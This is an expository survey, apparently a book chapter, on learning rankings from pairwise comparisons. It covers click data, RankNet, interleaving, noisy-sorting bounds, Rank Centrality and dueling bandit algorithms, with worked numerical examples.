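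The highest figure in the first column, 84.1%, is misleading. The rule that produced it always favours the result that Google ranked higher, so it would have been right 62.4% of the time even if everyone had clicked blindly on the first result. Its accuracy fell to 70% when the list was reversed. The students were also a small, young group who all used one search engine, so the percentages may not apply to other users, but the reasons for preferring one rule over another probably do.

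Joachims, Radlinski and Granka (2007) found that such comparisons are also accurate across a series of searches in which a user rewords a query. If someone skips all the results of one search and clicks on a result of the next, the learner can infer that they preferred the clicked page to those they skipped. The learner thus gets information about pages that the first search didn't find.

### RankNet

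Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, replaced the weighted sum with a neural network called RankNet. The network takes the features of one page and gives it a score s. The logistic link function, written here as σ, turns the difference between two scores into the probability that page i should rank above page j:

P(i,j) = σ(s(i) − s(j)).

If p is the probability that the network should have given, the loss for the pair is

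−p · log P(i,j) − (1 − p) · log(1 − P(i,j)).

When i is known to be better, p is 1 and the loss becomes

−log σ(s(i) − s(j)).

RankNet's loss is 0.13 if the better page leads by 2 points, 0.69 if the scores are equal, and 2.13 if the better page trails by 2 points. The loss keeps falling as the lead grows but never reaches zero, whereas the ranking support vector machine has no penalty once the lead reaches 1. When the better page trails by a wide margin, both losses grow roughly linearly with the gap. A mislabelled pair therefore distorts the result less than it would if the loss grew with the square of the gap.

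This loss is the negative Bradley–Terry log-likelihood of a single comparison. In the formula Burges and colleagues used, as in the Bradley–Terry model, no finite scores can make one page certain to beat another, because σ reaches 1 only when the gap between the scores is infinite. They nevertheless thought this limit made the Bradley–Terry model too restrictive. RankNet added a network that calculates the utilities from features.

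During training, the network scores both pages in a pair, and the learner adjusts the network's parameters to widen the gap in favour of the better page. The adjustment is larger if the gap was small or in the wrong direction. After training, the network scores each page separately and the search engine sorts the pages by score, which is much faster than running the network on every pair.

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, tested RankNet on 17,004 queries from a commercial search engine, with 569 features per page. People had rated some of the pages from 1 to 5, and the researchers used these ratings instead of clicks to form pairs in which the higher-rated page was preferred. The training set contained 384,314 pages and almost 3.5 million pairs.

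They measured success on the first 15 results for each query. A result at position j with rating r contributes

(2^r − 1) / log(1 + j),

and they scaled the total so that a perfect order scores 1. A page rated 5 counts 31 times as much as a page rated 1 in the same position. RankNet scored 0.488 with a two-layer network and 0.477 with a single layer, compared with 0.460 for the best of the older methods. The gain from the second layer was not statistically significant, and training took almost six hours instead of just over one. The scores were probably low partly because only about 1% of the test pages had ratings, so a good page without a rating counted as a mistake.

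RankNet's loss also penalizes a swap near the bottom of a list as much as one at the top, though users care mostly about the top. Burges and others later developed LambdaRank, which gives more weight to pairs whose order has a larger effect on the ranking's final score.

### Correcting for position

Skipped results give a learner useful comparisons, but only for the part of the list that users read. Later researchers tried to estimate how often people look at each position and to correct for it. The simplest version assumes that

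P(click) = P(user looks at the position) × P(page is relevant).

If people look at the first position 90% of the time and the fifth 30% of the time, a relevant page will get three times as many clicks in the first position as in the fifth. To correct for this, the learning algorithm weights each click by one divided by the probability that the user looked at that position. The weight is 1.11 for the first position and 3.33 for the fifth, so a relevant page collects the same average weight in either. A search engine can estimate these probabilities by occasionally swapping results, because any change in a page's clicks must then come from its position.

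In 2017, Joachims, Adith Swaminathan and Tobias Schnabel built these weights into a version of the ranking support vector machine, so that it could use clicks from the whole list without treating every unclicked page as rejected. The correction still assumes that a result's position doesn't affect whether people click on it once they have looked at it. That assumption fails when there is trust bias, which Aman Agarwal and colleagues added to the model in 2019. It is less clear how much these corrections help in practice. In 2024, Philipp Hager and colleagues tested several of them on data from the Chinese search engine Baidu and found that they improved predictions of clicks but did not consistently improve the rankings as judged by experts.

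### Interleaving two rankings

A search company often has two complete ranking functions and wants to know which one its users prefer. Interleaving mixes the two rankings into one list, so that every user compares them without knowing it. The company could instead show each ranking to a different group of users and compare their clicks, but clicks are a poor absolute measure of ranking quality.

Suppose someone searches for a museum, and two rankers put the same three pages in different orders:

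- Ranker A: opening hours, map, tickets
- Ranker B: map, tickets, opening hours

Joachims used balanced interleaving in his Striver experiment. Two rankers take turns adding results to a single list, and a coin toss decides which goes first. Suppose ranker A puts the opening hours first and the map second, while ranker B puts the map first and the tickets second. If A goes first, it adds the opening hours and B adds the map. A's second choice is already in the list, so A adds nothing, and B then adds the tickets. If B goes first, the list is map, opening hours, tickets. At any point in either list, a user reading down has seen about as much of A's ranking as of B's.

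To score the clicks, the experimenter finds the lowest result the user clicked and checks which ranker placed it higher. If that ranker had it in position k, the experimenter counts the clicks on each ranker's top k results, and the ranker with more clicks wins. If a user clicks only on the tickets, B wins, because B ranked the tickets second and A's top two don't include them. B also wins if the user clicks only on the map, and A wins if the user clicks only on the opening hours. This works well if people choose carefully, but someone who clicks on one of the three pages at random will give B the win two-thirds of the time.

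In 2008, Filip Radlinski, Madhu Kurup and Joachims introduced team-draft interleaving, which avoids this problem. The two rankers add pages to the list in rounds, like captains picking teams. In each round, a coin toss decides which ranker picks first, and each adds its highest-ranked page not yet in the list. A click counts for the ranker that added the page. In the example, A always adds the opening hours, B always adds the map, and whichever ranker wins the second toss adds the tickets.

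| The user clicks only on | Balanced interleaving | Team-draft interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| Opening hours | A wins | A wins |
| Map | B wins | B wins |
| Tickets | B wins | A or B, with equal chances |

Random clicks now favour neither ranker. However, if everyone wants tickets, team-draft interleaving will produce a draw on average, even though B is better because it places them higher.

After many queries, the usual summary is the share of wins for A plus half the share of ties, minus 50%. If A wins 40% of the queries, loses 30% and ties 30%, this gives

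40% + 15% − 50% = 5 percentage points in favour of A.

A lead of this size reaches twice its standard error after about 275 queries. Ties shrink the lead. With the same ratio of wins to losses and no ties, it would be 7 points, so a small lead may mean only that the two rankers usually return similar lists.

### Testing interleaving on real search engines

Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims tested both kinds of interleaving on arXiv.org, a repository of scientific papers. They made the site's own search engine worse on purpose, for example by swapping some of the top results with lower ones, so they knew in advance which of two versions was better. They also tested eight absolute measures, including the number of clicks per query and how often people left without clicking or reworded their query. With the data they had, none of the eight reliably tracked the quality of the search results, while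 both kinds of interleaving were accurate and consistent.

This is probably because people and queries differ so much. One person may click on five results where another clicks on one, and a person who leaves without clicking may have given up or may have found the answer in a summary. When different groups see different rankers, this variation adds noise to the comparison. Interleaving shows the same person results from both rankers for the same query, so most of the variation cancels out.

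The arXiv.org experiment used one site with specialist users and deliberately damaged rankings. In 2012, Olivier Chapelle, Joachims, Radlinski and Yisong Yue published a larger validation with data from Yahoo!, Bing and arXiv.org. They found that interleaving generally agreed with manual relevance judgments and needed roughly ten to a hundred times fewer queries than absolute click measures to detect a difference. They made it even more sensitive by learning how much credit to give each click instead of counting all clicks equally. This is strong evidence that interleaving can find the better of two rankers, at least for ordinary web and literature searches.

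Like any pairwise comparison, interleaving doesn't measure whether either ranker is good. A ranker may also win clicks by promoting pages with attractive but misleading summaries. Interleaving doesn't work for changes that can't be combined in one list of results, such as a new page layout. Each experiment compares only two rankers, so a company with six candidates may need 15 experiments to compare every pair.

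## How many comparisons a ranking needs, 1994 to today

Ranking many options by comparing them two at a time takes a lot of comparisons, whether the options are search rankers or anything else that people compare. Since the 1990s, computer scientists and statisticians have worked out how many noisy answers a learner needs to rank a set of options, and how much it can reduce that number by choosing its questions or by making assumptions about the answers.

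### The cost of one pair

If a learner collects m independent answers about one pair, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability theory, limits how often the observed share of wins differs from the true preference probability by t or more:

P(difference ≥ t) ≤ 2 · e^(−2mt²).

When people prefer a to b 55% of the time, most answers can favor b only if the observed share for a is at least 5 percentage points too low. Setting t to 0.05 and the limit to 5% gives m = ln 40 / (2 · 0.05²), or about 740 answers. A 60% preference takes about 185, because doubling the gap from 50% divides the number of answers needed by four.

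*Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) uses a version that counts only errors in the harmful direction, which drops the 2 in front and gives about 600 and 150 answers. Both versions are conservative because they hold for any preference probability. A normal approximation suggests that about 270 answers are enough for the 55% preference.

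A hundred options form 4,950 pairs, so 740 answers per pair would total about 3.7 million. Even then, each pair could have a 5% chance of being ordered wrongly. To be 95% confident that every pair is right, the learner would need about 2,440 answers per pair, or 12 million in total.

If the options have a true order, the learner can skip most of these questions by working out the answers from earlier ones. When the answers contain no errors, merge sort, which combines short sorted lists into longer ones, orders 100 items with at most 573 comparisons.

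### Sorting with noisy answers

*Computing with Noisy Information* (Feige, Raghavan and colleagues, 1994) studied sorting when the answer to each comparison is correct with at least some fixed probability above 1/2. Errors are independent, and the learner may repeat a comparison any number of times.

The obvious approach is to run an ordinary sort and decide each comparison by majority vote. If answers are right 55% of the time, 573 comparisons with about 2,000 answers each take 1.15 million answers, about a tenth as many as asking about every pair would take. But a single wrong majority can spoil the order, so each comparison needs more answers as the number of items n grows. The total then grows no faster than a constant times n(log n)².

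Feige and colleagues removed one of the logarithms with an algorithm that corrects its mistakes as it goes. It inserts items one at a time into a sorted list by binary search, comparing the new item with the middle of the list, then with the middle of the half where it seems to belong, and so on. At every step, it also compares the item with both ends of the current interval. If the item seems to lie outside, an earlier answer was probably wrong, so the search goes back a step. Once the interval is a single gap between neighbours, the algorithm keeps testing that gap and counts the confirmations, so one later error cannot undo them. With a few repeats per step, the search moves in the right direction at least two times out of three. It therefore places an item in order log n steps, and the whole sort takes order n log n comparisons. Feige and colleagues proved that no method can improve on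 this by more than a constant factor.

*Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* works out the constant. If each answer is wrong with probability e, and n is large, *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* shows that sorting takes about

[1/I(e) + 1/((1 − 2e) · log₂((1 − e)/e))] · n log₂ n

answers. Here I(e) = 1 + e log₂ e + (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), which is the amount of information, in bits, that one answer carries. The factor in square brackets is 2.3 when 10% of the answers are wrong, 43 when 40% are wrong and 173 when 45% are wrong. In the last case, 100 items would need roughly 115,000 answers, though the formula is exact only in the limit.

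Finding only the best item takes fewer comparisons than a full sort. Feige and colleagues describe a knockout tournament in which paired teams play one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third and so on. They compare it to the NBA championship. Few teams reach the long rounds, so the total stays below 3n games for n teams, or 177 games for 64 teams. The best team can still lose, but multiplying the number of games in every round by a constant times log(1/Q) reduces the chance of that to Q. The total still grows in proportion to n, without the factor of log n that a full sort requires.

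These results assume that every answer is right with at least some fixed probability, even for neighbours in the order. *Sorting and selection with imprecise comparisons* (2015) drops this assumption for close pairs. In its model, answers are correct when two items differ by more than a threshold and unpredictable when they don't. Comparing every pair and counting wins gives the best possible accuracy in this model, but 4n^(3/2) comparisons are enough for the same guarantee. For 10,000 items, that is 4 million comparisons instead of 50 million.

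### When each question can be asked only once

Sometimes a learner cannot repeat a comparison, for example because a football season is over or each pair went to a different expert. Braverman and Mossel (2007), in *Noisy sorting without resampling*, assumed one answer per pair, correct with probability at least 1/2 + γ, with independent errors. The learner can't expect to recover the exact order. If all answers are equally reliable, two items next to each other in the true order are equally likely to beat any other item, so only the comparison between them indicates which ranks higher, and that answer may be wrong.

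Braverman and Mossel therefore looked for the order that contradicts the fewest answers, which is also the maximum-likelihood order if all answers are equally reliable. Finding this order is NP-hard in general, so no known method is fast for every set of answers. The problem is easier when the errors are random. Braverman and Mossel proved that, with high probability, this order puts the average item only a constant number of places from its true position and no item more than order log n places away.

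Their algorithm inserts items one at a time, in random order. It compares each new item with several members of a block of neighbouring items and uses the majority answer to place it near its proper position. Answers about different pairs thus replace the repeated answers that Feige and colleagues used. The algorithm then searches for the best order among those that move items only short distances. One version needs only order n log n comparisons, so that many comparisons contain enough information to rank the items. But the upper bound on its running time is n raised to a power proportional to 1/γ⁴, and 1/γ⁴ is 10,000 when answers are right 60% of the time, so the algorithm isn't practical at that level of noise.

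The learner also has to choose the pairs as it goes. *Minimax Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Noisy Sorting* (2017) analyses an algorithm for N comparisons of randomly chosen pairs. Its limit on how far any item can be out of place is proportional to

(n²/N) · log n · log log n.

When N is around n log n, this bound is larger than n, so it guarantees nothing. The algorithm needs N to be around n², ignoring logarithms, to put every item within a few places of its true position.

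### Rank Centrality

Sorting gives an order but no utilities. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) showed how to estimate Bradley–Terry strengths from a fixed set of comparisons, using a random walk that moves between items and tends to end up on the winners.

At each step, the walker picks each of the current item's opponents with probability 1/d, where d is the largest number of opponents any item has. It moves to the chosen opponent with probability equal to the share of their comparisons that the opponent won, and otherwise stays put. An item's score is the share of time the walker spends on it in the long run.

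Suppose tasters compare three recipes, ten times per pair. A beats B seven times, A beats C eight times, and B beats C six times. Each recipe has two opponents, so d is 2. From A, the walker goes to B with probability 1/2 × 3/10, or 0.15.

| From | To A | To B | To C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the walker starts on a random recipe, the chances of being on A, B and C are 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 after one step, and 0.56, 0.27 and 0.17 after two. They settle at 0.596, 0.248 and 0.156. The Bradley–Terry model with these scores as strengths predicts that A beats B 71% of the time, A beats C 79% and B beats C 61%, all within two points of the observed shares.

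To see why this works, suppose that the Bradley–Terry model is true and the observed shares equal the true probabilities. If the walker's time on each item is proportional to its strength π, the traffic from i to j is proportional to

π(i) · π(j) / (π(i) + π(j)),

and the traffic from j to i is exactly the same. The two flows cancel for every pair, so the proportions stay as they are.

In simulations with 400 items, Negahban and colleagues found that Rank Centrality was about as accurate as maximum likelihood. Ranking items by their share of wins kept producing errors when each item had only a limited set of opponents, however many times the same pairs were compared. This is because an item with strong opponents wins less often than an equally good item with weak ones. Rank Centrality gives more credit for beating strong opponents, but it can still overrate items with little data. Its top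 two drivers for the 2002 NASCAR season had each entered only one race. Adding an imaginary win and loss to each pair, much like Newman's imaginary games, makes such mistakes less likely.

### Why it matters which pairs are compared

The compared pairs form a graph, in which each item is a point and each pair is a link. Negahban and colleagues proved that, with enough answers per pair, the relative error of their scores is very likely to be at most

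C · b^(5/2) · (κ/ξ) · √(log n / (k·d)).

C is a constant, k is the number of answers per pair, and b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. κ is the largest number of opponents any item has, divided by the smallest. The spectral gap ξ measures how quickly the position of a random walk along the links, ignoring who won, stops depending on where it started. Halving the gap can quadruple the number of comparisons needed for this guarantee.

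For example, suppose 100 items fall into two groups of 50, and the learner has compared every pair within each group but only one pair across them. It has data on 2,451 pairs, but its estimate of the groups' relative position depends entirely on the one pair that links them. The walker would also rarely cross between the groups, so the spectral gap is tiny. A few dozen more comparisons across the groups would help far more than additional comparisons within them.

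Long chains of comparisons also accumulate error. If the learner compares each of 100 items only with its neighbours in a line, it has to add up 99 estimated gaps to compare the two ends. If the errors in the gaps are independent and similar in size, the error in the sum is about ten times that of a single gap. Comparing every item with one reference item uses the same number of pairs, but any two items are then at most two gaps apart, so the error is at most about 1.4 times that of one gap. The reference has to be of middling quality, though, because it is hard to estimate the size of a gap from near-certain wins and losses.

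Enough random pairs usually give a well-connected graph. With 1,000 items and 1,000 random pairs, about 135 items would have no comparisons. About 3,500 pairs would bring the expected number of such items down to one. The required number of pairs grows as n log n for n items, and no method of analysis can avoid this, because an item without comparisons could belong anywhere in the ranking. For random pairs, Rank Centrality needs only slightly more comparisons than this minimum, as long as the strengths don't differ too widely.

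### Counting wins

Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, showed that counting wins can work very well even when the preference probabilities follow no model. They ranked items by Borda score, an item's chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. Under the Bradley–Terry model, or any other model with strong stochastic transitivity, this gives the usual order.

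Let Δ be the difference in score between the last item in the true top k and the first one outside it, and let m be the average number of comparisons per pair. Shah and Wainwright proved that the k items with the most wins are almost certainly the right ones if

Δ ≥ 8 · √(log n / (n·m)).

The total number of comparisons is therefore of order n log n / Δ². They also proved that with 1/7 in place of the 8, every method fails at least one time in seven on some set of preference probabilities, even if the Bradley–Terry model holds. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 56, which means a factor of about 3,100 in the number of comparisons, so the theorem establishes how that number grows but not how many comparisons a given study needs.

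This is consistent with the simulations in which ranking by wins kept making errors, because Negahban and colleagues repeated the same few pairs. Shah and Wainwright's result assumes that new comparisons keep reaching new random pairs, so lucky and unlucky draws of opponents average out.

Shah and Wainwright tested counting on three tasks with known answers. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk compared distances between cities (17% of comparisons wrong), the pitch of piano keys (20%) and the number of spelling mistakes in texts (40%). Counting found the top quarter of the items more accurately than a method designed for the Bradley–Terry model, and it ran about 100,000 times faster. The tasks had at most 16 items each, so this is only modest evidence that a more complicated method isn't always worth using.

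Counting wins is a poor way to get a full order when neighbours differ only in their results against each other. In the model where the higher item always wins with probability 1/2 + γ, neighbours' scores differ by 2γ/n, which is 0.001 for 100 items and 55% accuracy. The number of comparisons then grows as n³ log n, compared with n log n for the method of Feige and colleagues, which can concentrate its comparisons on the items near a new item's place.

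### Choosing the next question

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, asked how many fewer comparisons a learner would need if it already knew how the items were related. In their model, each item has a known position in d-dimensional space, and the person has an unknown ideal point and always prefers the item closer to it. Similarly, an optician who asks a patient which of two lenses is better needs only a few questions, because the possible prescriptions are related in a known way.

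Suppose a drinker ranks 100 coffees by how close each is to their ideal strength. If they prefer strength 5 to strength 3, their ideal must be above the midpoint, 4. The midpoints of the 4,950 pairs divide the scale into 4,951 segments (if no two midpoints coincide), and the segment that contains the ideal determines the whole ranking. The learner can find this segment with 13 questions by always asking about the middle of the remaining midpoints. With no known structure, the learner would need at least 525 questions in the worst case, even if every answer were correct.

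In more dimensions, each answer places the ideal point on one side of a plane. Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm takes the items in random order and asks about a pair only if its plane cuts through the region where the ideal point could still lie. Otherwise, it infers the answer from earlier ones. For n items in d dimensions, the average number of questions is of order d log n if all possible rankings are equally likely, though some arrangements of items need at least n − 1.

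Choosing questions at random loses almost all of this advantage. In the coffee example, the learner has to find the midpoints on both sides of the ideal, and a random half of all possible questions includes both only about a quarter of the time. In general, a learner who chooses at random would have to ask almost every question to be confident of the full ranking.

Heckel and colleagues made no assumptions about how the items are related. Their algorithm repeatedly compares each item with a random opponent and keeps a confidence interval for its Borda score, the probability that it beats such an opponent. Once the interval shows which part of the ranking an item belongs to, such as the top ten, the algorithm stops testing that item. Finding the top k takes roughly the sum of 1/gap² comparisons over all the items, where an item's gap is the difference between its Borda score and that of the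 nearest item on the other side of the cutoff. An algorithm that picks its pairs in advance needs roughly n/gap² comparisons, where n is the number of items and the gap is the smallest one. If 100 items have evenly spaced scores and the goal is to find only the best one, choosing pairs based on earlier results reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about 38, ignoring logarithms. The saving disappears if all the items above the cutoff have one score and all those below it have another.

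They then asked whether it helps to know that the Bradley–Terry model is true. If no preference probability is close to 0 or 1, an algorithm given the exact link function can reduce the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor. The gain is small because the model still leaves every item with its own unknown strength, and knowing the formula doesn't make comparisons between items of similar strength less noisy. The structure that Jamieson and Nowak assume helps far more because it replaces n unknown strengths with d unknown coordinates.

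The exception is when the outcomes of many comparisons are almost certain. Suppose 100 items follow the Bradley–Terry model and each beats the next one 55% of the time. The gaps add up, so the top item would lose to the bottom one only about twice in a billion comparisons. Sorting methods do well here because they can quickly rule out most of the places where an item might belong. In Heckel and colleagues' simulations with ten items, two algorithms that relied on the Bradley–Terry structure needed fewer comparisons than the researchers' own algorithm when some probabilities were very close to 1, but usually needed more otherwise. When the researchers replaced some probabilities with random numbers, those two algorithms often chose the wrong item, while the researchers' algorithm remained reliable. Assuming the Bradley–Terry model to reduce the number of comparisons therefore seems unwise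 unless many outcomes are nearly certain.

### Correlated answers and divided judges

All the limits based on Hoeffding's inequality assume independent answers. Suppose 74 people each answer the same question ten times, and the correlation between one person's answers is 0.5. Their 740 answers then give only as much information about what the whole population prefers as about 135 independent ones. If everyone always repeats their first answer, the 740 give only as much as 74. A mistake that all the judges share is worse, because asking them again will not reveal it.

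Jamieson and Nowak considered a single person who repeats any wrong answer when asked the same question again. Repeating a question about a and b therefore doesn't help, so their algorithm asks about a and c and about c and b, for many items c that may lie between them. If the person puts a before c and c before b, that counts as a vote for a over b. This works only if errors on different pairs are independent, and it can't settle the order of items with too few others between them. The researchers tested the algorithm on human judgments of how similar 100 sounds were, after using all the judgments to place the sounds in two dimensions. The algorithm used 14.5% of the comparisons, and its rankings disagreed with 31% of the human answers. A ranking based on the sounds' positions disagreed with 23%.

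Braverman and Mossel's proofs can allow for some dependence between answers, as long as each is still right with probability above 1/2 whatever the others were. Judges who make the same mistakes can violate this condition.

Disagreement between judges makes comparisons less informative even when each judge is consistent. Suppose 60% of people choose a over b nine times out of ten, and the other 40% choose b just as reliably. Overall, a wins 58% of the time, and detecting this preference takes 25 times as many answers as it would in either group alone. Shah and Wainwright simulated two groups with opposite rankings and found that counting still recovered the top items by average score, while the method designed for the Bradley–Terry model often failed. But the average is over both groups, and the smaller one may dislike the result. Jamieson and Nowak's method has more trouble with a mixed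 population, because it assumes a single ideal point and infers most of the answers instead of collecting them.

A divided population can also produce cycles, in which case there is no true order for a sorting algorithm to find. One response is to look for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons, as Braverman and Mossel did. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) uses a fast approximation of this for comparisons made by an AI model, and tests Rank Centrality as one of the alternatives. Removing contradictions can correct scattered errors but not a consistent bias. If an AI judge always picks the longer of two texts, it produces no contradictions, and the order that best fits its answers is a ranking by length.

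## The first dueling bandits, 2009 to 2011

Sorting methods try to use few comparisons, but a search engine that learns from its own users also has to keep its regret low. In *Interactively Optimizing Information Retrieval Systems as a Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and Joachims (2009) aimed to do this using the results of interleaving.

### Regret for both options

At each step, the learner chooses two options, shows both, and sees only which one won. It doesn't see how good either option was. Let ε(a,b) be the amount by which the preference probability exceeds 1/2:

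ε(a,b) = P(a,b) − 1/2.

If w* is the best option, and the learner shows w(t) and w′(t) at step t, its regret after T steps is

regret = Σ [ε(w*, w(t)) + ε(w*, w′(t))],

where the sum runs over all T steps. Suppose 60% of users would prefer the best ranker to w(t), and 55% would prefer it to w′(t). The duel then costs 0.10 + 0.05, or 0.15. Both options count because the user's list contains results from both, and the cost is the same whichever one wins. The learner cannot calculate its own regret, because it doesn't know which option is best.

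An ordinary bandit algorithm that has found the best arm can keep pulling it. A dueling algorithm has to show two options, and if they always had to be different, at least one would be inferior. With a runner-up that loses to the best option 55% of the time, this would add at least 0.05 to the regret per duel, or 50,000 over a million queries. Yue and Joachims therefore let the algorithm duel an option with itself. For a search engine, this means showing that ranker's list unmixed. Such a duel gives the learner no information, but it adds no regret if the ranker is the best one.

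Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe another definition of regret, called weak regret, which counts only the better of the two options. It suits cases where a person can take the better option and ignore the other, as a diner can with two dishes on a menu. The learner then has no regret when the best option overall is one of the two.

### Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent

A search engine that scores pages by a weighted sum of features can choose among infinitely many sets of weights, so it cannot try them all. Yue and Joachims's algorithm, Dueling Bandit Gradient Descent, keeps one current set of weights w and tests small changes to it:

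1. Start with some weights w.
2. When a query arrives, draw a random direction u of length 1 in the space of weights.
3. Form a challenger, w′ = w + δu. If it falls outside the permitted region, move it to the nearest point inside.
4. Duel w with w′, for example by interleaving their rankings.
5. If w′ wins, replace w with w + γu, again moving it back inside the region if necessary. If w wins, leave it unchanged.
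6. Go back to step 2 for the next query.

The number δ sets how far the challenger is from the current weights w, and γ sets how far w moves if the challenger wins. Suppose there are two features, w is (0.60, 0.80), the direction u is (0.80, −0.60), δ is 1 and γ is 0.01. The challenger is then (1.40, 0.20), which may produce a very different ranking. If it wins, the weights move only to (0.608, 0.794), so a single lucky win has little effect.

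The algorithm never measures how much better the challenger is, but on average its steps still lead towards better rankings. Suppose a challenger in direction u wins 55% of its duels and one in the opposite direction wins 45%. After 100 duels in each direction, w has taken about 55 steps one way and 45 the other, a net ten steps in direction u. Yue and Joachims proved that, averaged over all directions, the movement follows the slope of a smoothed version of the challenger's chance of winning, which averages that chance over all points within a distance δ. A larger δ makes the winner of each duel easier to detect, but the smoothed slope then matches the true slope less closely, and the challenger may give users worse rankings.

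Their guarantee on regret requires several assumptions:

- The permitted weights form a bounded region without dents or holes.
- Each set of weights has a hidden utility, which is a smooth function of the weights with a single peak. It is also strictly concave, which means that it curves downwards everywhere.
- The link function is symmetric and S-shaped, like the logistic curve.

With suitable values of δ and γ, the expected regret is then at most

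2λ · T^(3/4) · √(26·R·d·L).

R is the radius of the region, d is the number of weights, and L is the fastest rate at which the preference probability can change with the weights. The factor λ approaches 1 as T grows. The right δ depends on L, which would be unknown in a real system, but the regret still grows more slowly than T for many other choices of δ.

The theorem's limit on total regret grows as T^(3/4), so its limit on average regret per duel shrinks as 1/T^(1/4). Making the average limit ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as many duels. If R and L are both 1 and there are 367 weights, this limit stays above 1, the largest regret a single duel can have, for about the first 1.5 billion duels. The theorem therefore shows that the algorithm eventually improves, but it is little help in predicting how the algorithm will perform in practice.

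*Regret Analysis for Continuous Dueling Bandit* (Kumagai, 2017) reduced the growth of regret to √(T log T), using a different algorithm and stronger assumptions about the curvature of the utility. It also showed that this rate is the best possible, apart from the logarithmic factor. At 100 million duels, ignoring constants, √(T log T) is about 43,000, while T^(3/4) is a million.

### A web search test with simulated users

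Yue and Joachims first tested the algorithm on five artificial utility functions with 50 dimensions each. With the best step size they tried, its average regret was between 0.30 and 0.76, compared with about 1 for a point chosen at random. On the two functions where they plotted a comparison, it performed about as well as an earlier method that is given the exact preference probability after every duel.

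They then used a web search dataset from Microsoft with 367 features per page. The training set had 1,000 queries with about 50 pages each, and every page had a relevance rating from 0 to 4. The program simulated the comparisons without real users. For each simulated query, it scored both rankings on their top ten results with NDCG, the measure that Burges and colleagues used for RankNet. It then picked the winner at random, with probabilities given by the logistic function of ten times the difference in score. A ranking that scored 0.1 higher therefore won 73% of the time, and one that scored 0.02 higher won 55%.

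After 10 million comparisons, the algorithm's rankings scored about 0.595. A ranking support vector machine scored 0.612, but it learned from preferences between individual pages, while the dueling algorithm learned only from which of two whole rankings had won. With the best settings, the average score over the whole run was 0.584, so the simulated users did not see much worse results while the algorithm learned. But a small site with 10,000 queries a day would need almost three years to collect 10 million comparisons.

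The simulation broke some of the theorem's assumptions, which makes the method's success more encouraging. Small changes in the weights usually leave a ranking unchanged but sometimes swap two pages, so the utility was not smooth, and it probably had several peaks. However, all the simulated users preferred whichever ranking had the better relevance ratings. Real users disagree with each other, and their clicks depend on much more than relevance.

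### Interleaved Filter

In *The K-armed Dueling Bandits Problem*, Yue and colleagues studied the simpler case in which the learner chooses from a fixed list of K arms. Their algorithm, Interleaved Filter, picks one arm at random as the candidate and duels it with each of the others in turn, keeping a confidence interval for each preference probability. It permanently drops any arm that is clearly worse than the candidate. If an arm is clearly better, it replaces the candidate, which is dropped. When only one arm remains, the algorithm duels it with itself for the rest of the run.

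With six arms and a million planned duels, the algorithm needs roughly 6,500 duels between two arms to detect a 55% preference with the required confidence. It needs this many because its choice is final. The chance of ending up with the wrong arm is set at about 1/T, where T is the number of planned duels. Such a mistake can add at most about T to the regret, so it adds only about 1 to the expected regret. Setting this limit requires knowing T in advance.

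The analysis assumes that the arms have a true order and relies on two further conditions. Strong stochastic transitivity ensures that the best arm beats the candidate at least as reliably as any other arm does. The best arm is therefore at least as likely as any other to take the candidate's place, and the algorithm usually needs only a few candidates. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that, if a is better than b and b is better than c,

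ε(a,c) ≤ ε(a,b) + ε(b,c).

Under the logistic model, for instance, if three arms have utilities of 2, 1 and 0, the best arm leads the middle one by 23 points, and the middle one leads the worst by 23 points. The best arm leads the worst by 38 points, which is less than the sum of the other two leads, 46. Without this condition, two arms could be almost impossible to tell apart in a duel even though one lost to the best arm by far more than the other did. The algorithm could then spend a long time on duels with very high regret.

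With these assumptions, the expected regret is at most of order

(K/ε) · log T,

where ε is the best arm's lead over the runner-up. Telling two arms apart takes about 1/ε² duels, but each duel between nearly equal good arms costs only about ε, so the total grows as 1/ε. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi report that this is the optimal order for the problem.

### Six rankers from arXiv.org

Real preferences may not satisfy these conditions. In *Beat the Mean Bandit*, Yue and Joachims (2011) reported interleaving experiments run on arXiv.org with six ranking functions. The table shows how often the ranker in each row beat the one in each column.

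| | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% | 54% | 61% | 61% |
| B | | 55% | 56% | 58% | 60% |
| C | | | 54% | 51% | 56% |
| D | | | | 54% | 50% |
| E | | | | | 51% |

A is the best ranker. A duel between B and E therefore has a regret of 0.05 + 0.11, or 0.16, while a duel between A and F has a regret of 0.11, even though F is the worst ranker. A duel between D and F has a regret of 0.15, and the learner gains almost no information about which of them is better, because each wins half the time. The 2011 paper halves these figures by averaging the two terms instead of adding them.

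A beats B and B beats D, so strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat D at least 56% of the time. A beats D only 54% of the time. Yue and Joachims therefore relaxed the condition by adding a slack factor γ, which has nothing to do with the step size in gradient descent. If a is the best arm and b is better than c, they require only that

γ · ε(a,c) ≥ the larger of ε(a,b) and ε(b,c).

For A, B and D, γ must be at least 0.06/0.04, or 1.5. When γ is 1, the condition is the same as the strong one, but applies only to comparisons that involve the best arm. If it also had to hold for D, E and F, no value of γ would be large enough, because D beats E 54% of the time and E beats F 51% of the time, but D and F are tied.

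Yue and Joachims write that the six rankers satisfy the triangle inequality, but their figures contradict this. A leads D by 4 points and D is level with F, so the inequality limits A's lead over F to 4 points, but the actual lead is 11. They note that their results extend to a weaker inequality, which multiplies this limit by a constant. For A, D and F, the constant would have to be at least 2.75.

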